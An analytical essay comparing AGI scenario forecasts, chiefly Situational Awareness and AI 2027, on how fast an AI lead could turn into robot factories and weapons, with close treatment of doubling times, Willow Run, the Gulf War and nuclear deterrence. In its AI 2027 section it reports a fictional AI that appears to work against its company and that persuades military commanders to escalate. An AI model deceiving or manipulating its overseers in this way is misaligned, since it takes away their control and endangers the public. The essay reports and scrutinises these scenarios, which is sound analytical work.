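# How AGI scenario forecasts model turning an AI lead into military production

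## What the scenarios claim and how to compare them

An AGI scenario forecast is a story, with dates, about what happens as AI matches and then surpasses people at intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. In several of these stories, whoever leads in AI turns that lead into factories, robots and weapons within a few years, sometimes months, and the military balance shifts.

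Most of the argument comes from four texts. *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, aims to persuade readers that AGI by 2027 is plausible and that the US government will end up running the effort as a defence project. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, was published in April 2025. It describes events largely month by month, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy. Dean wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story* over three Sundays to set down his own mainline expectations. It opens in January 2026 and puts the decisive breakthrough in 2032. *AI 2040: Plan A*, released by AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends that the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040.

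Agreement among these four texts is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. Three come from one small group or its members, and Kokotajlo, who founded that group, worked at OpenAI, as Aschenbrenner did. On the growth of a robot economy, *AI 2027* also refers readers to an analysis its authors "basically agree with", *The Industrial Explosion* by the research organisation Forethought.

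### What kind of claim a scenario makes

A probability forecast gives the odds of an event that someone can later check. When *AI 2027* came out, for example, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder (an AI that does the best engineer's coding work, faster and more cheaply) was 2030, so he thought it about as likely to come before then as after. A scenario describes one possible path in detail, and each added detail makes the whole path less likely. If a scenario needs five things to happen, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Real scenarios need far more than five things to happen.

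A detailed scenario forces its writer to choose and justify specific figures, such as how many robots factories produce each month at the end of 2028, rather than just say that AI will transform manufacturing. Critics can then challenge those figures and the reasons for them. AI Futures Project wrote its scenario period by period until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and wrote it again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

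The year in the title of *AI 2027* has misled people. It was the authors' modal (single most likely) year for AGI, and their medians were later. The mode and median differ when the probabilities have a long tail. For example, a forecaster might give 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028 and 12 percent to 2029, and spread the remaining 53 percent thinly over later years. 2027 would then be the most likely single year, but AGI would still probably arrive in 2030 or later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means that roughly four in five futures would go more slowly.

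Planners also use scenarios to test a strategy against several plausible futures instead of relying on one. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes methods for doing this. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, gives policy-makers five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

*Plan A* is a policy proposal in the form of a story, and AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the story stipulates that America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would. If the treaty in the story is never signed, that won't be evidence about how fast robots can multiply. But the engineering and economics in the story are still forecasts and can be checked like any others.

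Aschenbrenner mixes forecasting with advocacy. He describes his main claim about a government AGI project as "not normative, but descriptive", but the same series has a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*. His estimates of what AI could do need to be separated from his case for what America should do about it.

### From a lead in software to armed force

An AI lead is how far one developer or country is ahead in AI capability, usually measured in months. Some of the military claims involve only software. In *AI 2027*, officials worry that a six-month lead could decide a cyberwar, and Aschenbrenner imagines hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces. Neither requires new factories, but the robots and weapons in other claims do, and producing them always involves the same sequence of physical steps.

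First, AI has to design better robots, weapons and production machinery than people have, and somebody has to test them. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner grants that physical testing is fundamentally slower than simulation and counts this among the reasons robots might cause a few years of delay.

The designs then have to be manufactured, either in new factories or in existing ones that are retooled, meaning changed to make a different product. *AI 2027* uses the Second World War as a precedent, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks, and supposes that superintelligent managers would convert factories faster. Its factories are in special economic zones (SEZs), where governments waive ordinary regulations so that AI can direct rapid construction. *Plan A* also has zones, but their main purpose is to let all parties monitor what happens inside them.

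Output then has to grow, and the scenarios rely on what this comparison will call the robot economy, meaning the AI-run factories, machines and robots that largely build more of themselves. Weapons have to come out of the same output, so robots that are building new factories can't be making missiles. In *AI 2027*, most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and only some into arms. This is sensible if a country expects to fight in several years, but dangerous if it might have to fight soon.

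Finally, armed forces have to be able to use what the factories send them. They need maintenance, tactics, training, and commanders who know when to trust the machines. In *Modern War Journal* (2026), published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, the editors state the general problem: "Innovation does not equal advantage." Aschenbrenner writes that the United States would have to "completely reshape US forces" within a matter of years.

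The sequence is supposed to end in a decisive military advantage, meaning superiority great enough to defeat or coerce a rival, including one with nuclear weapons. That requires much more than having more drones than the rival. A country could complete every step on the list and still be deterred from attacking because enough of its opponent's nuclear missiles would survive to retaliate.

The total time depends a good deal on whether the steps overlap. Suppose design takes six months, building the factories takes a year, and training units takes another year. The whole sequence would take two and a half years if the steps ran one after another, but only one year if all three could run at once. In that case, faster design wouldn't shorten it further. AI helps most obviously with design, so a scenario in which designs take only weeks doesn't by itself show that weapons would be ready within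 months.

### Doubling times

Doubling time is how long the robot economy, or an output such as robots per month, takes to double. If the doubling time is T, output multiplies by 2^(t/T) over a time t. Take a country that makes 1,000 robots a month. If output doubles every year, it makes 2,000 a month after one year, 4,000 after two, and 32,000 after five. If output doubles every month, it grows by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096, in the first year, reaching about four million robots a month.

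The doubling times under discussion vary widely. AI Futures Project estimates that today's world economy doubles in about twenty years, and that its imagined special economic zone (SEZ) economy would double in about one year if it were fully autonomous. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the world made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months.

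| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years (world economy) | 1.04 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 year (SEZ economy in *AI 2027*) | 2 times | 32 times |
| 6 months (humanoid robots, 2025) | 4 times | about 1,000 times |
| 1 month (illustration) | about 4,000 times | about a billion billion times |

No planet has the raw materials to reach the bottom right-hand figure, so a very short doubling time can only describe a burst, and anyone who proposes one should explain what ends it. Fast growth from a small starting number is also weak evidence about growth at scale. Output of humanoids can double twice a year from 16,000 without straining the supply of motors or steel, but that doesn't show what would happen at 16 million.

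Retooling further complicates the comparison because it produces a one-time jump in output rather than a doubling time. If a government orders ten car plants to switch to making robots, robot output may rise a hundredfold in a year, but there may be few suitable plants left to switch the next year. Growth after that depends on how fast robots and factories can make more robots and factories, which the first year's figures don't measure.

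An industrial explosion is accelerating growth in physical production once robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. It is a stronger claim than steady doubling because the doubling time keeps shrinking. If four successive doublings take twelve, six, three, and one and a half months, output grows sixteenfold in less than two years. At a constant doubling time of twelve months, the same growth would take four years. Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first. According to the forum version of the essay, this is partly because the loop in which robots make more robots has a longer time lag than the one in which AI makes smarter AI.

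Doubling time also determines how much extra hardware an AI lead produces. Suppose two countries begin with equal factories and the same doubling time, but one starts six months earlier. If output doubles yearly, the leader makes 2^(6/12), or about 1.4 times, as much as its rival at any later date. If output doubles monthly, it makes 2⁶, or 64 times, as much. If the country that is behind in AI begins with twice as many factories, it out-produces the leader in the yearly case despite starting late, but in the monthly case the leader still makes 32 times as much. Much of the disagreement over whether a few months' lead could decide a war is about which of these doubling times is more realistic.

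Differences in growth rate take effect more slowly, but they compound. In Alexander's example from *Introducing Plan A*, one country grows by 150 percent a year and another by 100 percent, and after ten years the faster one is nine times as large.

### When AGI arrives, and how long production takes afterwards

Conversion speed is the time from having AGI or superintelligence to producing robots or weapons in a stated quantity. Any estimate needs to specify both the starting point and the endpoint. In *AI 2027*, the leading company announces AGI in July 2027, superintelligence follows in December, and production reaches a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The conversion therefore takes about a year from superintelligence, or about seventeen months from AGI. Comparing one scenario's time from superintelligence with another's time from AGI can make them appear to disagree when they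 don't. Comparison is even harder because AGI is loosely defined; The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) calls it "a fuzzy term for human-level machine intelligence".

When AGI arrives and how fast military production follows are separate questions, though readers often conflate them. In July 2025, AI Futures Project moved its median date for the superhuman coder a year and a half later. If every date in the story shifts by the same amount, superintelligence arrives in mid-2029 and production reaches a million robots a month in mid-2030, so the conversion still takes a year. The revision is evidence about software, not about whether a factory can switch from cars to robots in a few months. A scenario can therefore be right about either the arrival date or the speed of production and wrong about the other. A mistake about production is harder to spot, because a correct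 arrival date makes the rest of the story look sound.

Critics, too, may accept a scenario's forecast of when AGI will arrive but reject its forecast of how quickly AGI will change the physical world. A writer in *Nautilus* objects that frontier researchers tend to "overestimate the pace at which the world can be changed", and criticizes Aschenbrenner's scenario of robots building factories to build more robots. Someone could agree and still expect AGI next year.

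Forecasters usually call the period from AGI to superintelligence "takeoff". Aschenbrenner thinks it could take less than a year. Dean's story splits in 2032 according to how long takeoff lasts, with superintelligence arriving a few months after the superhuman coder in one branch and about eighteen months after it in the other. *AI 2027* warns that AI progress during 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than it describes. That range does not apply to its factory projections for 2028.

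The two questions are partly linked, because the later AGI arrives, the more robots, power stations and trained technicians there may be for it to work with. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, robots already do several basic service jobs before the software breakthrough, and China has about five times as many of them as the United States. If AGI arrives late, as in that scenario, conversion to military production could be fast, and it could favour a different country.

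## Situational Awareness and the claim that a lead of months decides wars

Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the kind of military superiority that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. If AI improves fast enough, he adds, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. The two claims depend on different weapons, and only the weapons in the first require factories on a large scale.

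### From automated research to robot factories

Situational Awareness starts with AI that can do an AI researcher's job, which it calls "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Developers would then run something like 100 million copies of it. The essay forecasts that the copies would make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year, making AI software about 100,000 times as efficient. But they would have no more computing power for experiments than human researchers have. The essay calls this probably the most important bottleneck, and because of it assumes that a millionfold increase in research effort speeds up progress only about tenfold.

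*Situational Awareness* also answers the objection that ideas get harder to find as a field matures. By its rough estimate, AI algorithms became 100 times as efficient over four years, while research effort at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. If a hundredfold gain in efficiency lets a lab run 100 times as many AI researchers, and the next hundredfold gain takes only ten times the effort, the process can sustain itself. The figure for research effort is loose, but it is explicit enough for critics to dispute.

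*Situational Awareness* describes a fast scenario, in which AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028, and a slower one. In the slower scenario, AI makes research 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026–27, at least three times as fast in 2027–28, and ten times as fast in 2028–29, when superintelligence follows.

He then expects superintelligence to spread to other fields. He imagines a billion AI scientists, engineers and technicians fitting the technological progress of the 20th century into less than a decade. They would do as much research as they could in simulation, and use robots that move at least ten times as fast as people for the rest. He sees robotics as mainly a software problem, because robot hardware is "well on its way to being solved", so he expects AI researchers to solve it with at most a few years' delay. In factories, AI would first direct human workers, and then robots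 would replace them. The only timing he gives for the switch to robots is "soon".

Situational Awareness explains in a footnote why it expects an industrial explosion. Today, a country that keeps adding machines gains less and less from each one, because it has a limited number of workers to run them. Once factories can make robots that do the work, labour no longer limits production, and factories can build more factories. This explains why growth might speed up, but not by how much, and the growth figures in Situational Awareness vary widely. One chapter suggests growth of 30 percent a year or more, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". The chapter on military power says only that growth could reach tens of percent. At 30 percent a year, an economy doubles in about 2.6 years and is about 14 times as large after a decade. With two doublings a year, it would grow that much in less than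 two years.

He also reproduces a table, based on work by the economist Robin Hanson, of how long the world economy took to double in each era. It lists 230,000 years under hunting, 860 under farming and 15 under industry, with three question marks for superintelligence.

| Step | Reason given | Time given |
|---|---|---|
| AGI to superintelligence | AI researchers speed up algorithmic progress at least tenfold | About a year; possibly a few months or a few years |
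| A century of technology | A billion AI researchers, simulation and fast robots | Less than a decade |
| Capable robots | Mostly a software problem | A few years' delay at most |
| Factories run by robots | Robots replace human labour | "Soon" |
| Growth of the robot economy | Factories build more factories | From 30 percent a year to several doublings a year |
| Rebuilding the armed forces | Rivals would otherwise overtake them | "A matter of years" |

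The last row gives a reason a country would want to rebuild its forces quickly, but it isn't evidence that the country could.

Aschenbrenner is much more careful about data centres than about weapons. He calculates that the United States would need about 1,200 new wells to power a 100-gigawatt computing cluster with natural gas, and that 40 rigs could drill them in less than a year. It would also need about $100 billion of power stations, and he allows two years to build one of the more efficient kind. He writes of "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones" but doesn't say how many factories these would require, what the factories would cost or how long they would take to build.

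### What a lead of months would buy

If a century of military progress takes less than a decade, each year brings at least ten years' worth. At ten years per year, a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, which is the gap Aschenbrenner sees between the coalition and Iraq. A six-month lead equals about five years, and a two-month lead less than two. Armies often fight with equipment more than five years behind the newest. Military technology would have to advance at 40 times its historical pace for a six-month lead to equal 20 years.

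The claim about months therefore needs a different argument, which Situational Awareness provides. In the middle of an intelligence explosion, a few months could separate AI that is roughly as capable as people from AI that is far more capable. The first superintelligences might then be enough to decide a war before anyone deployed them widely. They might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, design pathogens, or direct a limited number of drones that threaten to kill every opposing leader. This is the most tentative part of the essay's military case, full of "plausible" and "perhaps", and the essay does not estimate the chance that any of these attacks would work.

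Production time matters a great deal if the leader needs more than hacking. Suppose a country reaches superintelligence six months before its rival and then takes two years to get new weapons into mass production. By the time the first ones leave the factory, the rival has had superintelligence for eighteen months. If both build equally fast, the leader has a six-month head start in output, and how much that helps depends on how quickly output doubles.

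The rival could also attack during those two years. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner describes a "limited window" in which countries would have a big incentive to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before the enemy could use them to build missile defences or drone swarms. Slower production would lengthen that window.

The leader in AI may not be the faster builder. Situational Awareness warns that China could outbuild the United States, noting that in a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire US has. It uses this to argue that China could compete in building giant computing clusters. It doesn't extend the argument to weapons production, although power stations and construction crews would be just as useful there.

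Situational Awareness describes a compressed century in which an army goes from horses to tanks in a couple of years, gets nuclear missiles a couple of years after that, and gets stealth aircraft a couple of years later. That pace would also be a problem for mass production, because each generation of weapons would be out of date about two years after it appeared. A factory that took a year to build would have perhaps one useful year of production. A country might do better to wait for the next design, unless it expected to fight before then.

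### The Gulf War took two decades to prepare

The Gulf War is his main evidence that a moderate technological lead can be decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, in well-prepared defences, and the coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. He gives the losses as 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 coalition tanks against more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. In an interview quoted in Miessler's *Podcast Summary*, he puts the kill ratio at 100 to 1 and attributes it to "better sensors on their tanks".

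American Heritage's *From Saigon to Desert Storm* (2026) reports that few people even at the Pentagon expected such a one-sided war, since Iraq had 900,000 soldiers, years of combat experience and the best equipment its oil money could buy. Malkasian (2021) calculates that about one coalition soldier in 3,700 died, compared with 2 to 5 in every 100 in most previous wars. New equipment also worked the first time it was used in combat. The National Interest's *The War America's Enemies Study That Changed Everything* lists GPS navigation among the technologies first used in combat during the war. This evidence supports the view that experts can underestimate what better technology will do in battle.

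But the coalition's technology was far from new by 1991. Between 1965 and early 1972, American aircraft flew 871 sorties against a bridge in North Vietnam, the Dragon's Jaw, and lost 11 planes without destroying it. In May 1972 they brought it down with laser-guided bombs, according to the Charleston Mercury. Such weapons weren't widely used in the Gulf until nearly two decades later. In between, according to American Heritage, the US military reinvented itself. That change could have happened faster, because the United States was mostly at peace and in no great hurry. Still, the force that won in 1991 had been training with much of its equipment for years. The war provides evidence of what such a force can do, but very little about how quickly a country could create one.

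The 100-hour ground war also came after the coalition had spent more than five months assembling forces in the region and weeks bombing Iraq. According to Malkasian, the air campaign destroyed a fifth of Iraq's troops, tanks and armoured personnel carriers before the ground attack began, and divisions in the field shrank by 40 percent. Iraq let the build-up go ahead, but a nuclear power that expected to lose everything within a year or two would have good reason to try to stop it.

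Historians also disagree about how much credit the technology deserves. The Pentagon's report to Congress declared a "military-technological revolution", and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls its conclusions "exuberant". Malkasian writes more cautiously that the victory "appeared" to signal a revolution in warfare. The National Interest reports that potential adversaries later studied American weapons and narrowed the gap.

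Aschenbrenner's other analogy is the Spanish conquests, in which Cortés took the Aztec empire with about 500 Spaniards and Pizarro took the Inca empire with about 300. He credits superior technology along with "strategic and diplomatic cunning". The cunning was important, since Cortés fought alongside many thousands of indigenous allies. Smallpox also killed a large part of the population he was fighting. The conquests are a reasonable precedent for a small, clever group exploiting its enemies' divisions, so they fit Aschenbrenner's worries about hacking and persuasion fairly well. They are not evidence about arms production, because the Spaniards brought their weapons with them.

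### Destroying a nuclear deterrent

Aschenbrenner goes further and says a lead in superintelligence would "likely" be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons. He describes three ways to counter its deterrent. Better sensors and data analysis could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into enemy territory, then find and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. (*AI 2027* also includes drones and missile defences.) He also mentions switching off the weapons remotely as an example of what entirely new science might allow.

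He gives no timetable for any of these, and they would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one before it can fire. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only about 60 percent of the time. Against 100 mobile launchers, even a 99 percent chance of destroying each one gives only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. In the Gulf War, coalition aircraft controlled the skies and hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers throughout, yet investigators afterwards couldn't confirm that they had destroyed even one. Superintelligence might do far better, but the Gulf War analogy can't show that it would.

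Missile defence has to deal with whatever survives. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 percent of some 300 missiles, letting about three through. That is a great success against conventional warheads, but three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the leader could win "without taking significant casualties".

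His answer is to use many interceptors per missile, and it has some force. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target and the misses are independent, ten will all miss only about once in a thousand attempts. But a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool them all, in which case thousands more wouldn't help. A shield with thousands of interceptors per missile also depends on the industrial explosion, so a country with a lead of months would have to gamble on finding nearly every weapon first.

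In the meantime, the target country could build more launchers or prepare to fire as soon as it detected an attack. The attacker would have to move millions of drones into position without triggering the retaliation they were meant to prevent.

### Critics of the speed

Early reviewers mostly disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that language models could not reason and that nobody knew how to stop them from making things up. He pointed to a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43 percent and people averaged 84. Later results weakened his argument about reasoning. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, soon afterwards, and Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reports that a Google model scored 94.3 percent on a test of graduate-level science, up from about 60 percent for the best model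 in 2024. Kannegieter did not dispute how fast weapons production could follow AGI.

In *Notes on Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness paper*, Rostcheck (2024) finds superintelligence by 2027 "probably realistic" but thinks Aschenbrenner greatly underestimates the distance from the laboratory to widespread use, "mistaking a clear view for a short distance". He argues that regulation and physical construction move more slowly than software, and that building things would take time even with a large population of humanoid robots. A comment in *On Dwarksh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* makes much the same point about chip plants, power stations and drone factories. It adds that nanotechnology wouldn't avoid the delay, because somebody would have to research it first, but that hacking or extremely persuasive messages to key officials might be quick enough.

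Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this. He accepts that society will create obstacles, but thinks competition could force governments to remove man-made barriers to military production. He also expects integration to get easier as AI improves. Today's software often requires a company to change how it works, while an AI worker could fit in like a new colleague. Eventually, he writes, a factory wouldn't need a redesign, because its owner would "just bring in the humanoid robots".

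This is a good reply to people who expect AGI to spread as slowly as earlier technologies did, but a weaker one to Rostcheck. A humanoid robot that can use existing tools saves the cost of a redesign, but somebody still has to build the first million robots in factories that don't yet have them. Aschenbrenner includes that early production in his few years of possible delay but doesn't explain why a few years would be enough.

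Some readers think Aschenbrenner is too cautious. *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions* is less confident than he is that AI trends will continue, but says that if the AI workers he describes do arrive, his timelines from that point seem "strangely slow". That is a fair challenge to his account of research, though he can point to an explicit bottleneck in reply. He offers no comparable calculation for factories, so it is difficult to say whether his timeline for them is too fast or too slow.

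Dubach also questions whether anyone can keep a long lead. In January 2025, only months after o1 came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had comparable reasoning ability. Aschenbrenner had expected China to catch up by stealing American secrets. According to Dubach, DeepSeek caught up by using published research and reverse engineering, which better security at American labs would not have prevented. If leads normally last months, the Gulf War comparison, which requires a lead of years, may never apply. A lead could still widen once AI automates AI research, and Aschenbrenner would presumably say that this is when it matters.

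### Industrial mobilisation by 2026

The military forecasts in *Situational Awareness* can't be tested until superintelligence exists, but Aschenbrenner also made dated forecasts about industry and government. He expected worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 and $2 trillion in 2028, with electricity as the main constraint. He thought that by 2027 or 2028 the leading American labs would more or less voluntarily merge into a government-led project, and that Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

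In early 2025, Aschenbrenner's forecast of a trillion dollars of investment a year looked too high. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* noted that Stargate, the data-centre venture led by OpenAI and its partners, had promised $500 billion over four years, roughly a tenth of that annual rate. By May 2026, however, Dubach judged that most of Aschenbrenner's technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on track. Power had become the binding constraint, and companies had turned to gas as Aschenbrenner predicted, with Meta ordering ten gas plants for one planned data-centre complex.

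The political forecasts had done much worse. As of May 2026, Dubach found no merger of the labs, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies building AGI together. The government had not used its power to direct private industry under the Defense Production Act for such a project, and it had loosened controls on chip exports. In November 2025 the White House did launch the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in government science, and described it in language that recalled the Manhattan Project. Some of the forecasts' deadlines run to 2028 or later, so this verdict is provisional.

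Turbine supply, a detail in the successful half of that record, is evidence against fast conversion. Aschenbrenner recognised that turbines would be the hard part of a gas build-out, but thought the job "doable" and allowed about two years for an efficient plant. Dubach reports that waiting times for large gas turbines have reached six years. The buyers include some of the world's richest companies, which have wanted the power badly. Superintelligent managers might expand turbine production faster than today's manufacturers have, but they would start with the same foundries and backlog.

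## Special economic zones and a million robots a month in AI 2027

*AI 2027* gives dates and quantities for the factories that Aschenbrenner left vague. Its plot splits in October 2027, when a committee must decide whether OpenBrain, the fictional company leading the world in AI, should keep using a system that seems to be working against the company. OpenBrain keeps using it in the "race" ending, but shuts it down and builds safer systems in the "slowdown" ending. Both endings have special economic zones (SEZs) in 2028 and a headline figure of a million robots a month.

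### The build-out in each ending

In the race ending, OpenBrain has superintelligence by December 2027. Its newest system, Agent-5, persuades American commanders that China is developing terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Around the middle of 2028, both governments set up networks of special economic zones, centrally planned by AI. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs move to the zones for very high pay. The factory designs are generations ahead of anything in use, so Agent-5 guides workers through every detail of construction over smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more. By the end of the year, the zones make a million new robots a month, though AI 2027 leaves it unclear whether that figure is for both countries combined or for each.

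By late 2029 robots and factories have overcrowded the zones, and governments around the world create more. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the old zones, the new ones and "large parts of the ocean". Over the next three months it covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels.

The slowdown ending gives more detail about the first few months. In February 2028, OpenBrain's AI is better than top human experts at nearly every intellectual task, but it isn't yet superintelligent. America and China announce their zones that month. Designing new robots is quick, but buying, assembling and moving equipment holds up production. AI Futures Project reasons that the United States builds about a million cars a month, so a company that bought and converted 10 percent of the car factories might make 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, now worth $10 trillion, can buy those factories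 with a fraction of a percent of its shares. It starts converting factories, and forecasts in the story put production at a million robots a month by mid-year.

By May the zones are running. AI systems phone every supplier to track every part, and watch every factory worker through a camera. The new robots match or beat human dexterity in most kinds of movement. There are too few robots to take everybody's job. The Pentagon gets priority, but most go to factories and construction sites. The robot army remains much smaller than human armies.

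Factories convert faster in the slowdown ending than in the race ending. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, four months later than in the race ending, yet the zones are due to reach a million robots a month about six months earlier. They get there two or three months after superintelligence, compared with a year in the race ending. Part of the difference is that the slowdown's factories start converting before superintelligence exists. The rest probably reflects how rough the dates are.

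### What counts as a robot

The million units include general-purpose humanoids, self-driving vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. Many are stationary, and AI Futures Project gives the example of new metal 3D printers that make tiny objects far more precisely than today's. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that runs a podcast, Kokotajlo describes a package of machines for building more factories, including mining robots, construction robots and ore-processing equipment.

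Because each self-driving vehicle would count as a robot, a million robots a month is a much easier target than a million humanoids. A car factory could switch to making such vehicles with fairly small changes.

Humanoids also need much less material than cars. If a car weighs about two tons, the converted tenth of the American car industry makes 200,000 tons of product a month, enough for two million humanoids of 100 kilograms each. This overstates the factories' capacity, because a humanoid has far more motors and joints for its weight. In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, an online discussion of robot production, one commenter suggests that a kilogram of humanoid might need twice as much processing as a kilogram of car, which would reduce the figure to a million a month. So the tenfold rise after February wouldn't require robots to build ten times as many factories, because part of it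 could come from making smaller products in the same plants.

But the broad definition of "robot" makes the total hard to interpret. A delivery van, a milling machine and an armed drone each count as one robot, so a million robots a month could be mostly weapons or mostly machine tools.

It's debatable how many humanoid robots anyone would want at first. If AI can direct unskilled people by phone, those people could fill the same role. Humanoids could still be worth building because one design can do many jobs, which matters when factories can mass-produce only a few models.

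### Why the conversion might take months

Alexander, who wrote much of the scenario's prose, explains its logic in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. People who expect AI to change the world gradually usually argue that a shortage of computing power slows AI research, and that regulation and the time it takes to build factories slow automation. Under both constraints, AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the extra chips to get a little smarter again, a process that could take decades.

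*AI 2027* mostly rejects the first bottleneck. Its AI improves through better software on existing chips and reaches superintelligence before the outside world has changed much. The second bottleneck then applies all at once, so the scenario has to estimate what full superintelligence could do with roughly today's factories, rather than how fast slightly better AI could improve a partly automated economy. Superintelligent managers strengthen the case for speed, but suppliers of motors, batteries and machine tools haven't had years of rising demand in which to expand, which weakens it.

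Alexander thinks superintelligence would need money, government support and factories, and would get all three. Investors would be eager to provide the money. Governments would fear falling behind, since a country growing at 25 percent a year can't delay for long when a rival grows at 50 percent. Factories are cheap by the standards of AI companies. He points out that in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined.

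The robots might not cost much either. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* puts the price of a humanoid at about $100,000 at a world output of perhaps 10,000 a year, and suggests that costs fall by around 20 percent with each doubling of production. Going from 10,000 a year to 12 million takes about ten doublings, which would cut the price to roughly $10,000. A year's output at a million a month would then cost about $120 billion, a small sum for a $10 trillion company.

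The estimate of how long conversion would take comes from the Second World War. Ford took about three years from the government's request to reach a rate of one bomber an hour at Willow Run in Michigan. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Alexander calls this the fastest conversion the team could find, and also "a comedy of errors". He thinks superintelligence might do the same job three times as fast, in about a year. Ford built Willow Run on farmland rather than converting an existing plant, which helps his case a little, since a car plant already has walls, power and a workforce.

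In the scenario's appendix, however, AI Futures Project guesses that the conversion would go about five times as fast as in the war. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the best industrial managers are far better than good ones, which suggests that human ability isn't close to a limit. If Elon Musk can build things twice as fast as other leading industrialists, he argues, superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. Multiplying the two gives a factor of four, and he settles on "maybe five".

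At three to five times Willow Run's speed, three years of work would take about seven to twelve months. The slowdown ending allows four or five months, which is seven to nine times as fast as Willow Run. AI Futures Project acknowledges in a note that this is "a faster conversion of assembly lines than has happened historically". It finds the speed plausible because superintelligences would direct the work at every level. They would tell workers over video calls which piece to install where, while also talking to every supplier and tracking everything on order.

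The same note cites a statement by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. The story has almost a million superintelligences, each as far above Musk as he is above an ordinary construction manager, and they also think faster. But AI Futures Project takes Huang's statement with "a massive grain of salt", and says it would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

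The discount is sensible because Huang was praising a very large customer. Musk's company also put the data centre in an empty appliance factory in Memphis and filled it with chips that Nvidia had already designed and other firms had made. The project shows that good management can greatly speed up the installation of finished equipment, but it is weak evidence of how fast anyone can make the new kinds of equipment that a robot factory needs.

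How much management can help depends on how much of the three years at Willow Run went on physical work, such as making machine tools and pouring concrete. If half did, and the other half went on mistakes, paperwork and waiting for decisions, a superintelligence that eliminated the second half would only double the speed. To go five times as fast, it would have to fit all the physical work into about seven months, which would take faster ways of cutting metal and shipping parts as well as better plans. Comparing Musk with his rivals can't show whether that is possible, because even Musk's companies wait for machine tools.

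Alexander credits Kokotajlo and the other forecasters with having "done their homework" on fast automation, but says he is sceptical of the one-year conversion and can object only on "vague heuristics". In the same discussion of robot production, one commenter guesses that the world could make a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, which is about 80 times the scenario's rate of a million a month.

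### A car factory's weight in cars

Once the factories have switched over, growth depends on how quickly the robot economy can reproduce itself. AI Futures Project estimates that this would take a year in zones that make everything themselves. It bases the estimate mainly on the fact that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year.

AI 2027 acknowledges that its calculation is rough. Tesla's factory in Shanghai has 4.5 million square feet of floor space. Without a figure for the factory's weight, AI 2027 estimates it from the Empire State Building, which has 2.77 million square feet and weighs 365,000 tons. At the same weight per square foot, the factory would weigh about 590,000 tons, though the real figure is probably lower because a skyscraper needs stronger supports. The factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it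 produces its own weight in cars in under five months.

But a car factory buys steel, glass, batteries and chips from other factories, which depend on mines, refineries and power stations. An economy that reproduces itself has to reproduce those too. If they weigh five times as much as the car factory, its output would take more than two years to match the weight of the whole system. A ton of car is also easier to make than a ton of precision machine tools. On the other hand, superintelligence might design lighter factories that need less concrete and run day and night. A year seems a reasonable guess for how long a very well-run robot economy would take to reproduce itself, but the car factory comparison doesn't show that the guess is cautious.

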